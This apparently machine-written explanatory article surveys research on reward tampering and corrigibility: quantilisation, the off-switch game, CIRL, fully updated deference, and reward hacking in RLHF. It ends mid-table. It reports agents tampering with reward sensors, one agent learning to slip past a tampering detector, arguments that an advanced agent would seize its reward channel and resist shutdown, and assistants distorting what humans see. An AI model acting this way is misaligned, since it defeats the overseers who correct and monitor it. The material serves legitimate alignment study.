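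The researchers also trained a detector that caught nearly all tampering by an ordinary agent, then penalised a new agent whenever the detector flagged tampering. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it reliably reflected long-term consequences, which a person's approval might not. The guarantee also fails if tampering raises the approval of some actions more than others. For example, a jammed block that always gives the same number provides no information about the person's approval.

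A decoupled approval agent is not a latent-objective maximiser, because it has no hypotheses about a hidden quantity and no observation model. Uesato and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since neural networks rarely give accurate estimates of uncertainty. The agent avoids the incentive to tamper because of how it collects its data, but a small change to the algorithm can bring the incentive back. The Q-learning version asks about some actions more often than others and has to reweight its updates to compensate. Without the reweighting, it can converge on tampering even with the same kind of feedback, and in REALab its tampering rate rose from 12 to 19 per cent. This supports Byrnes's point that knowing what an agent will pursue requires looking at the whole algorithm, not just the reward function.

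### Settling for a good enough reading

An agent that can't cross-check its reward readings can still avoid relying on the highest one. *Quantilisation*, which Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor's work, means choosing at random among the good options instead of choosing the best one. Their simplest quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

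Let N be the number of states and τ the threshold. Because high rewards are common by assumption, at least (1 − τ)N states pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and the others are truly worth at least τ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

τ × (1 − q/((1 − τ)N)).

The best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. For the ten-room house with two corrupt rooms, it is 0.69, which is still poor but better than 0.9.

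Randomness helps because in the worst-case world the agent's preferred state is corrupt, and a quantiliser has no single preferred state. Randomness would make no difference if the corrupt states were scattered at random. The agent must also randomise over where it collects reward, not just over its actions. If nearly every action leads to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will still end up there.

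Everitt and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid where one corrupt tile gave a reward reading of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The good tiles were worth 0.9 and the empty ones 0.1. With four good tiles, an ordinary Q-learning agent averaged a reading of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009 after a million steps. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 had almost the same average reading but an average true reward of 0.77.

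The quantiliser's results varied widely between runs because it earned almost no true reward when it settled on the corrupt tile. With only one good tile, its average true reward was 0.05 with a threshold of 0.8 and 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2. An even choice between the good tile and the corrupt one would give 0.45. The experiment didn't include a latent-objective maximiser, so it shows only that random choice can improve on signal maximisation when good options outnumber corrupt ones.

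Quantilisation gives up little observed reward if honest success scores nearly as well as the exploit. The circling boat scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning boat, so a quantiliser could give up that 20 per cent and choose from many ways of winning. If tampering earns a far higher reward than honest work, the agent has to give up more observed reward to include honest options, though it may still gain true reward.

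### Rewards that the agent does not see

A missing reading causes less trouble than a false one, because the agent knows that it is missing. But there are some hidden rewards the agent can't learn about. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of two states that differ in reward but look and behave exactly alike. If the agent doesn't already know which state is better, it can't learn this from experience.

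The post contrasts this with Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but someone could check whether the person survived. Valuing people one never meets is different from valuing a being whose existence has no effect that anyone could observe.

To rule out the second case, Kosoy defines a state by everything that could be observed from it under any course of action. Two states that no experiment could distinguish are therefore the same state and have the same reward. An even chance of being in either of two states must have the average of their rewards, because no experiment could distinguish it from a single state that mixes the two. Kosoy proves that rewards defined this way, provided they vary continuously with the state, are exactly those that some experiment can measure. The experiment eventually ends, and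 its average result equals the reward of the state in which it began.

An agent may ruin an outcome by observing it. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips, so the agent has to learn from occasional glimpses and otherwise keep the shutter closed. In another example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can see every ball's position and colour, but has to weigh one to know how well it is doing.

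Rewarding the agent with its own current estimates, as in the discussion of Byrnes's slot definition, would hide how much it loses through ignorance. If one of the two indistinguishable states is worth 1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one, the estimated reward is always 0.5. Every policy therefore has zero regret when measured against that estimate, although an agent that knew the truth would earn 1 per step.

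Kosoy's regret bound depends on how long the measuring experiment takes, and it assumes that no mistake is irreversible. That assumption excludes many real dangers, including the agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot may have good reason to step in front of a bullet, but if the bullet destroys it, it can't run an experiment afterwards to find out whether the person survived.

The monitored decision processes of Parisi and colleagues are more concrete. A *monitor*, with its own states, actions and costs, determines whether the agent sees each reward. Earlier models were simpler. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* notes that in active reinforcement learning, for example, the agent can always see the reward at a cost. With a monitor, the agent may not have that option, for example when the monitor is a supervisor who comes and goes at random.

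*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem *solvable* if one policy is best under every reward function that the agent could never distinguish from the true one, and *unsolvable* otherwise. The corridor with two coins is solvable, because pressing the button reveals the value of both. If the button revealed only the small coin's value, and the large coin could be worth either 10 or −10, no policy would be best in both cases, and the agent could never learn whether its own was the right one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* recommends pessimism in such cases. The agent should assume the worst about any reward it can never see, because this gives it the highest return it can guarantee.

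### Could the reward itself be the goal?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that experiments can make the problem worse. Their agent learns about its goal from observations, so the argument applies directly to agents that treat reward as evidence.

Cohen explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the *distal* hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera sees.

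The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. The reward that arrives will match the paper. Cohen says that this refutes the distal hypothesis, so the agent goes on to maximise what the camera sees. Its best plan is then to take control of the camera and make sure that nobody can ever interfere. The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
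2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If the agent has enough possible actions, some course of action would probably give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It is likely to beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

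Cohen points out that some of these assumptions can fail. The third is false for an agent that knows only a chessboard, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a hypothesis about computers and memory cells. The fourth may fail for an agent that cares about only the next few rewards, because an experiment could take too much of its time. Cohen has also designed a theoretical agent that violates the second, but doubts that designers would build one by accident.

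Critics of the first assumption reply that a trained system may never think about reward at all. Cohen answers that an agent moved from one unfamiliar video game to another can do well only by treating the score as information about what to do. This shows that some tasks require an agent to reason about a score, but it leaves open whether the agent would do so in everything else it does.

The paper test is less decisive than Cohen suggests. It refutes the distal hypothesis only if the agent assumes that every reading is accurate. If its observation model allows for something blocking the camera, both hypotheses predict that the reading will match the paper, so the test does not change their probabilities. The claim that no observation can refute the proximal hypothesis still holds, but then no observation can refute the distal hypothesis either.

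Whether a latent-objective maximiser tampers therefore depends on its initial beliefs and on how much harm tampering does. Suppose it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and the world is currently at 0.6. Showing the camera a 1 would gain 0.4 if the proximal hypothesis is true. If the distal hypothesis is true, the agent would lose only h, the harm the trick does to the world. The agent tampers if 0.1 × 0.4 is greater than 0.9 × h, or if h is less than about 0.044. Even an agent that is 90 per cent sure that its goal is a better world will fool the camera if this does little harm. Taking the camera away from people by force would do great harm, so the same agent would avoid that unless it gave the proximal hypothesis much more weight.

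The designer could try to rule out the proximal hypothesis with examples. One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that someone would have to send that message through a physical device, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough of these complications might make every proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and Cohen thought this was worth investigating. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is for the designer to exclude such hypotheses from the start, but the designer would have to recognise them in whatever terms the agent uses to describe the world.

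Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, because people would switch off an agent that tampered before it had secured its position. The REALab agents tampered without planning to secure their position, but they were in a simulation with nobody there to switch them off.

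## Does uncertainty about the objective make an agent cautious and open to correction?

De Font-Reaulx argued in the comments on *Reward Function Design* that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate would hesitate to act with too much conviction. It would be especially wary of irreversible actions, because later evidence might show that what looked valuable was not.

### The value of waiting

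Suppose the office robot finds a stack of papers on the floor. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case shredding them is worth 4, and a 30 per cent chance that someone needs them, in which case shredding them is worth −6. Shredding them now is worth, on average,

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.

If the robot waits until morning, the manager will tell it what the papers are. It will then shred them only if they are rubbish, and this has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The difference of 1.8 is the *option value* of waiting, and the robot waits if the expected harm from leaving the papers out overnight is less than 1.8.

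The robot has less reason to wait when it can undo an action. Suppose it can put the papers in a cupboard, which is worth 4 if they are rubbish and only −1 if someone needs them, because the robot can bring them back in the morning. Moving them now is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5. If waiting lowers the value by 0.5, then waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3, so the robot moves them at once, although it would have waited before shredding them.

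So far this supports de Font-Reaulx, but the robot waits only because it expects to learn something. If the manager is never coming back, shredding is worth 1 and leaving the papers alone is worth 0, so the robot shreds them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with an average and behave in exactly the same way. Unreliable evidence also makes waiting less attractive. If the manager's answer is right only 80 per cent of the time, the option value drops from 1.8 to 0.88. Doubt about past readings can therefore make an agent more cautious, but the agent becomes less cautious if it also doubts the readings it will get in future.

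An ordinary Bayesian agent that is unsure of its reward function can be just as cautious. Suppose a signal maximiser thinks that shredding will bring a reading of 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, and that it can find out which by morning. It does the same calculation and waits. The two kinds of agent agree here too if sensor errors average zero whatever the agent does.

Treating reward as evidence adds caution about things the signal leaves out. If the robot's program rewards only clear floor, a signal maximiser knows that shredding will bring a reading of 4 whatever the papers are, so it has no reason to wait. A latent-objective maximiser that knows what the program leaves out still sees a 30 per cent chance that shredding would be a mistake, so it waits for the manager's answer even though that answer won't change the reading.

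### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A designer can build the whole agent around evidence of this kind. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, or CIRL, a human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ. Both players know how probable each value of θ was at the start, and each sees what the other does. As in Russell's proposal, the latent objective is the human's reward function, and the human's behaviour is the robot's evidence about it. (A related method, inverse reward design, takes the reward function that a designer wrote as the evidence.)

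Planning for two agents who know different things is usually far harder than planning for one. In CIRL, however, θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the game to a single-agent planning problem, in which each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ. To act optimally, the robot needs to know only the present state and its current probabilities for θ.

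Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one type or 50 of each. It initially considers all values of θ equally likely. If θ = 0.51, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

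Earlier methods of inferring a reward function from behaviour assume that people act as they would if nobody were watching. A person who is teaching a robot does not act that way. This complicates the observation model, because what an action reveals about the reward depends on how the person expects the robot to interpret it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* applies this framework to a robot that can prevent a human from switching it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its worth to the human, U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

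Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A human who errs 10 per cent of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
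|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

With a perfect human, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit from good actions and the expected harm from bad ones. In the first row these are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

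If the human sometimes errs, the robot in the second row does better by bypassing the off switch. The break-even probability is 0.9, the same as the human's accuracy, so the robot defers only while the human's judgement is more reliable than its own. A designer may want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler being driven to preschool by a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

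They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The steepness is averaged over the robot's belief. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the first term would be zero and the robot would want to protect itself. The robot accepts a human's decision because that decision carries information about U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaces the bell curve with arbitrary beliefs, allows any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

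For a signal maximiser, a person's decision to press the switch is evidence of failure only if it predicts low readings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a no-go result for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutdown brings a reward of 0 for ever, while a tampering action permanently sets the reward to more than twice the highest ordinary one. Even great uncertainty about the state of the world does not make the agent accept correction.

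Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the result's assumptions would hold for an AI. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sensible agent might doubt that it will update correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse free information because the information could be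 misleading, and this kind of caution makes the agent less willing to defer.

An agent that is uncertain about the objective may still act without asking if it could mishear the answer. In one of Neth's examples, an AI assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its owner, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant always understands the answer. If it confuses "yes" and "no" with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so it should book without asking once e is above about 1.2 per cent. If the range is −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking without errors is worth 18, so the assistant should ask unless e is above about 31 per cent.

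### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this a basic flaw in the approach, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument.

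Suppose an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions, and no single outcome does well on all of them. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. If it could achieve 10 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, then guessing between the two, or splitting its effort, is worth 5. Letting the humans switch it off is better than guessing if they are less capable but know what they want, and would achieve 7 on their own. But the AI can do better still by staying on, finding out which function is right, and then pursuing it. If finding out reduces the value it achieves by 1, this is worth 9.

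Shutdown is irreversible, so the reasoning that led the robot to keep the papers leads this AI to keep itself running. The pressure against giving up options that de Font-Reaulx describes can therefore make an agent resist correction.

A designer might try to make the AI believe that it cannot learn which function is right. Arbital replies that the AI defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour depends on the right function, so it can learn about that function by watching them. If no observation could settle the question, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had one fixed objective.

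In the numerical example, the AI is right to stay on if one of its three functions is what people want, because they too are better off with 9 than with 7. The objection matters when none of the candidate functions is right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While it is unsure of the colour, it might do better to let people switch it off and pursue their own aims, which would probably involve a lot of that colour. But it can also ask people which colour they prefer, learn that it is red, and make red paperclips.

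In an exchange included in the article, Russell argued that a way to learn human values is progress even if nobody can write those values down, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress for someone who cannot guess the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But if the rule leads the AI to learn the wrong thing, the AI will pursue it, and having learned it from people gives the AI no reason to accept shutdown.

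Russell also maintained that, for the reasons in the original paper, the AI would let people switch it off because its beliefs start weak and converge only gradually. Arbital's counterargument to this kind of reply is that an AI can look ahead. If it foresees that it will eventually want to run things without interference, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. The disagreement is then mostly about whether designers can give the AI a set of hypotheses that includes the right one.

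### Errors in the hypotheses

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases where uncertainty about the objective fails to make an agent cautious and open to correction. In one, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the AI believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

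The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ and treats the human's instructions as evidence. But it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the AI is faulty and θ = 1, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the expected total. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.45, so people would do better not to run the AI at all, even if it has an off switch that it is free to ignore.

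Designers could instead hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order. The human then recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one, which gives an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a faulty AI can reach its goal by a route where the off switch does not work, it will take that route. A large reward for shutting down would make even a sound AI shut down. If the reward only equals what the AI would otherwise have earned after reaching the switch, the AI will still avoid the switch whenever doing so brings even a trivial gain.

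One proposed safeguard is for the AI to follow orders during a trial period and then check how well its model predicted them. Carey describes an AI that cannot tell a good action from a similar bad one. It sees the human repeat what looks like a single action, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and repeats the bad version forever.

Supporters of assistance games (the class of games that includes CIRL) can answer that their theorems hold when the AI's hypotheses are correct, and that a broader set of hypotheses would catch more errors. Carey responds that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that nobody can carry out Bayesian reasoning on that scale. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the AI's design were wrong. Carey thinks such a module could be described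 within the CIRL framework.

### When neither side sees everything

*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL agent never stays on when a vigilant human would ask it to shut down. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that without that condition, the agent can avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

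A person asks an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system (only the human sees it) | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the unique best arrangement. The AI bypasses a rational person because it knows whether the code is legacy or modern and the person does not.

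An AI can always defer to the human without loss if the human sees everything the AI sees, and it never needs to defer if it sees everything the human sees. Garber and colleagues prove that between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the best AI defer less often. A communication channel too narrow to carry everything that one side knows can have the same effect.

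An assistant may also have reasons to interfere with what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identify three:

- It may know something it cannot say. If a user asks for a list of software versions and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible, the assistant can help by hiding the others. This reason disappears if the assistant can simply tell the user.
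- It may want to learn what the human prefers. A user choosing between two similar computers reveals nothing about a more important preference for one type of processor. By making one computer appear to have the other type, the assistant turns the choice into a test. It has no need to do this if the user can state the preference, or is willing to signal it by making an otherwise worse choice.
- It may expect the human to make mistakes. A user must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so that its expected value is 4. If the user errs more often when the difference looks small, the summary can bring an average of 3.93 and the manual 3.86.

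An agent with no reason to corrupt its own evidence may therefore still have reasons to influence what evidence someone else sees. The assistant that disguises the computer does so to improve its own estimate of θ. Emmons and colleagues point out that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. In the software example, a user who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

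### Playing assistance games

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with about ten possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

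With PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Metoyer used, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. Working with a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 per cent and saved the human about 4 actions.

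Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also noticed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others, treating the correction as evidence about the plan, as the theory predicts. However, the houses in training and testing came from the same collection, so the assistant's starting beliefs were close to correct. It also had no off switch to disable. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

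They also suggest a version for language models, in which the hidden objective would be a written task description. A second model would play the user, and a third would judge the finished conversation against the description. An assistant that fooled the user would still score badly with the judge, and one that was unsure of the task would have a reason to ask questions.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees a preference θ, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both see the shared reward. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have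 earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists think is false. The guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover a person whose preferences change in response to what the assistant does.

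## Do current training methods treat reward as the goal or as evidence?

The assistant in an assistance game keeps learning about the objective while it acts, but developers usually train language models in two separate stages. First, they use people's judgements as evidence of how good an answer is. Then they train the model to maximise the resulting estimate as if it were the goal.

### Fitting a score, then maximising it

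In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r. They usually assume that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either, and if A's score is higher by 2, the person picks A 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. At this stage, the worth of an answer is a latent objective, each choice is an observation of it, and the formula is the observation model.

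The second stage trains the language model, now called the policy π, to maximise

E[r] − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the model before this training stage, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, if one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 55-fold.

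The score enters this formula as an exact number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model gives no margin of error. The labels lose information too, because a person who is 51 per cent sure and one who is 99 per cent sure produce the same label. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training on human labels, an AI judge's opinions or an automatic checker's verdicts as maximising a simplified stand-in for an objective that nobody observes.

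Discarding the uncertainty does more harm when the score is not the average of a full set of beliefs. An agent that expects no further evidence can act on such an average, but a fitted score need not be one. Suppose an answer's worth has mean 0 and variance 1 before any evidence. An ordinary answer, similar to thousands in the data, scores 1 with an error variance of 0.1, and a strange answer scores 2 with an error variance of 4. The updating rule from the polishing example estimates the ordinary answer's worth at 1/1.1 = 0.91 and the strange one's at 2/5 = 0.4. Training on the raw score therefore favours the strange answer, although a latent-objective maximiser would write the ordinary one.

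The policy finds more such answers as it optimises harder. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training went on, the ordinary reward model's score and the gold score diverged. Other researchers have found that policies trained this way write longer answers and flatter their users.

The score can also be approximately recovered from the trained policy. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish a model's answers after this stage from its answers before it. The network's scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original reward. This result shows what training pushed the model towards, but not whether the model itself aims at it.

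### Choices without reasons

A recorded choice shows which answer a person preferred, but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show how much this can matter in *Alignment Tampering*. They prepared a language model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

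In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. A survey of human judges gave similar figures, 36 and 1.3 per cent. But when the two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the version without "AI" higher 79 per cent of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77 per cent of such pairs. After the second stage, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19 per cent to 100 per cent.

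The judge's choices could mean that the judge likes good answers or that the judge likes the word. A learner that kept both hypotheses could request a comparison to tell them apart, but a single fitted score mixes them together. The policy also wrote the answers that the judge compared, so it influenced its own learning process in the sense that Armstrong and colleagues define.

Better beliefs about the reward would not have fully solved this problem. Hahm and colleagues also used outside reward models that had no bias towards the word "AI". Picking the highest-scoring of several answers still selected more answers that mentioned AI, because this policy's good answers were the ones that contained the word. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the link between the word and answer quality.

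### Inverse reward design

A hand-written reward function is also evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) has the robot treat the written reward as an observation and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

They describe a path by its features φ, such as the number of tiles of each terrain that it crosses, and a reward function by a list of weights w, so that the path's reward is w·φ. The designer has true weights w* in mind and writes down weights w̃ after considering a training environment M. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths that a robot would take in M if it followed w̃. The likelihood of the written reward is then

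P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(λ × w*·φ̃).

A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. The number λ says how reliably the designer manages this. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ exp(λ × w·φ̃) × P(w) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up exp(λ × w·φ̃) over every reward the designer could have written.

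In the main example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, and she forgets that lava exists. The robot crosses no lava on that map whatever reward she writes, so the lava count in φ̃ is always zero and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass from Alice's reward, but its belief about lava stays the same as its prior.

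The robot's next move depends on how it uses this belief. Suppose it assigns a 90 per cent probability to lava being harmless and a 10 per cent probability to every lava tile carrying a penalty of 10. A shortcut across two lava tiles adds 4 to the robot's reward before any lava penalty. The shortcut's expected value is 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 2, so a latent-objective maximiser takes it. In the worst case its value is 4 − 20 = −16, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round the lava.

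Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because an agent that maximises expected reward uses only the average weights. The test maps in their experiment were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided it in the simple versions. In another version, one sensor confused lava with the target and another confused lava with grass. The robot using worst-case planning went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

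The method also worked when the robot had 50 raw sensor values instead of a lava detector, and Alice's reward was a linear function of those values. It did considerably worse when her reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The robot's caution in these results comes from two separate choices: treating the reward as evidence and planning for the worst. Planning for the worst would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The inference needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it has to solve planning problems, which is slow in large environments. It also assumes a simple kind of designer error and does not model systematic mistakes.

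Later work gives the robot more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot treats these as independent observations of one true reward, so the reward written for a map with lava can provide evidence about lava that was missing from the first map. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) removes the requirement that the true reward be a weighted sum of features, and allows any set of candidate true rewards for which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible.

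### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

For language models, the usual way to keep some uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Large disagreement suggests that the training data provide little information about an answer's quality. Coste and colleagues proposed combining the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

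Hahami and colleagues show that one formula covers all three:

pessimistic score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the reward models. They derive it by imagining an opponent who may shift belief towards low rewards but pays a price for each shift. If β is very large, the opponent can do nothing and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. They suggest using the same β as in the second stage of training, so that there is no extra setting to tune.

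Say eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer 1 and the other two give it 0:

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
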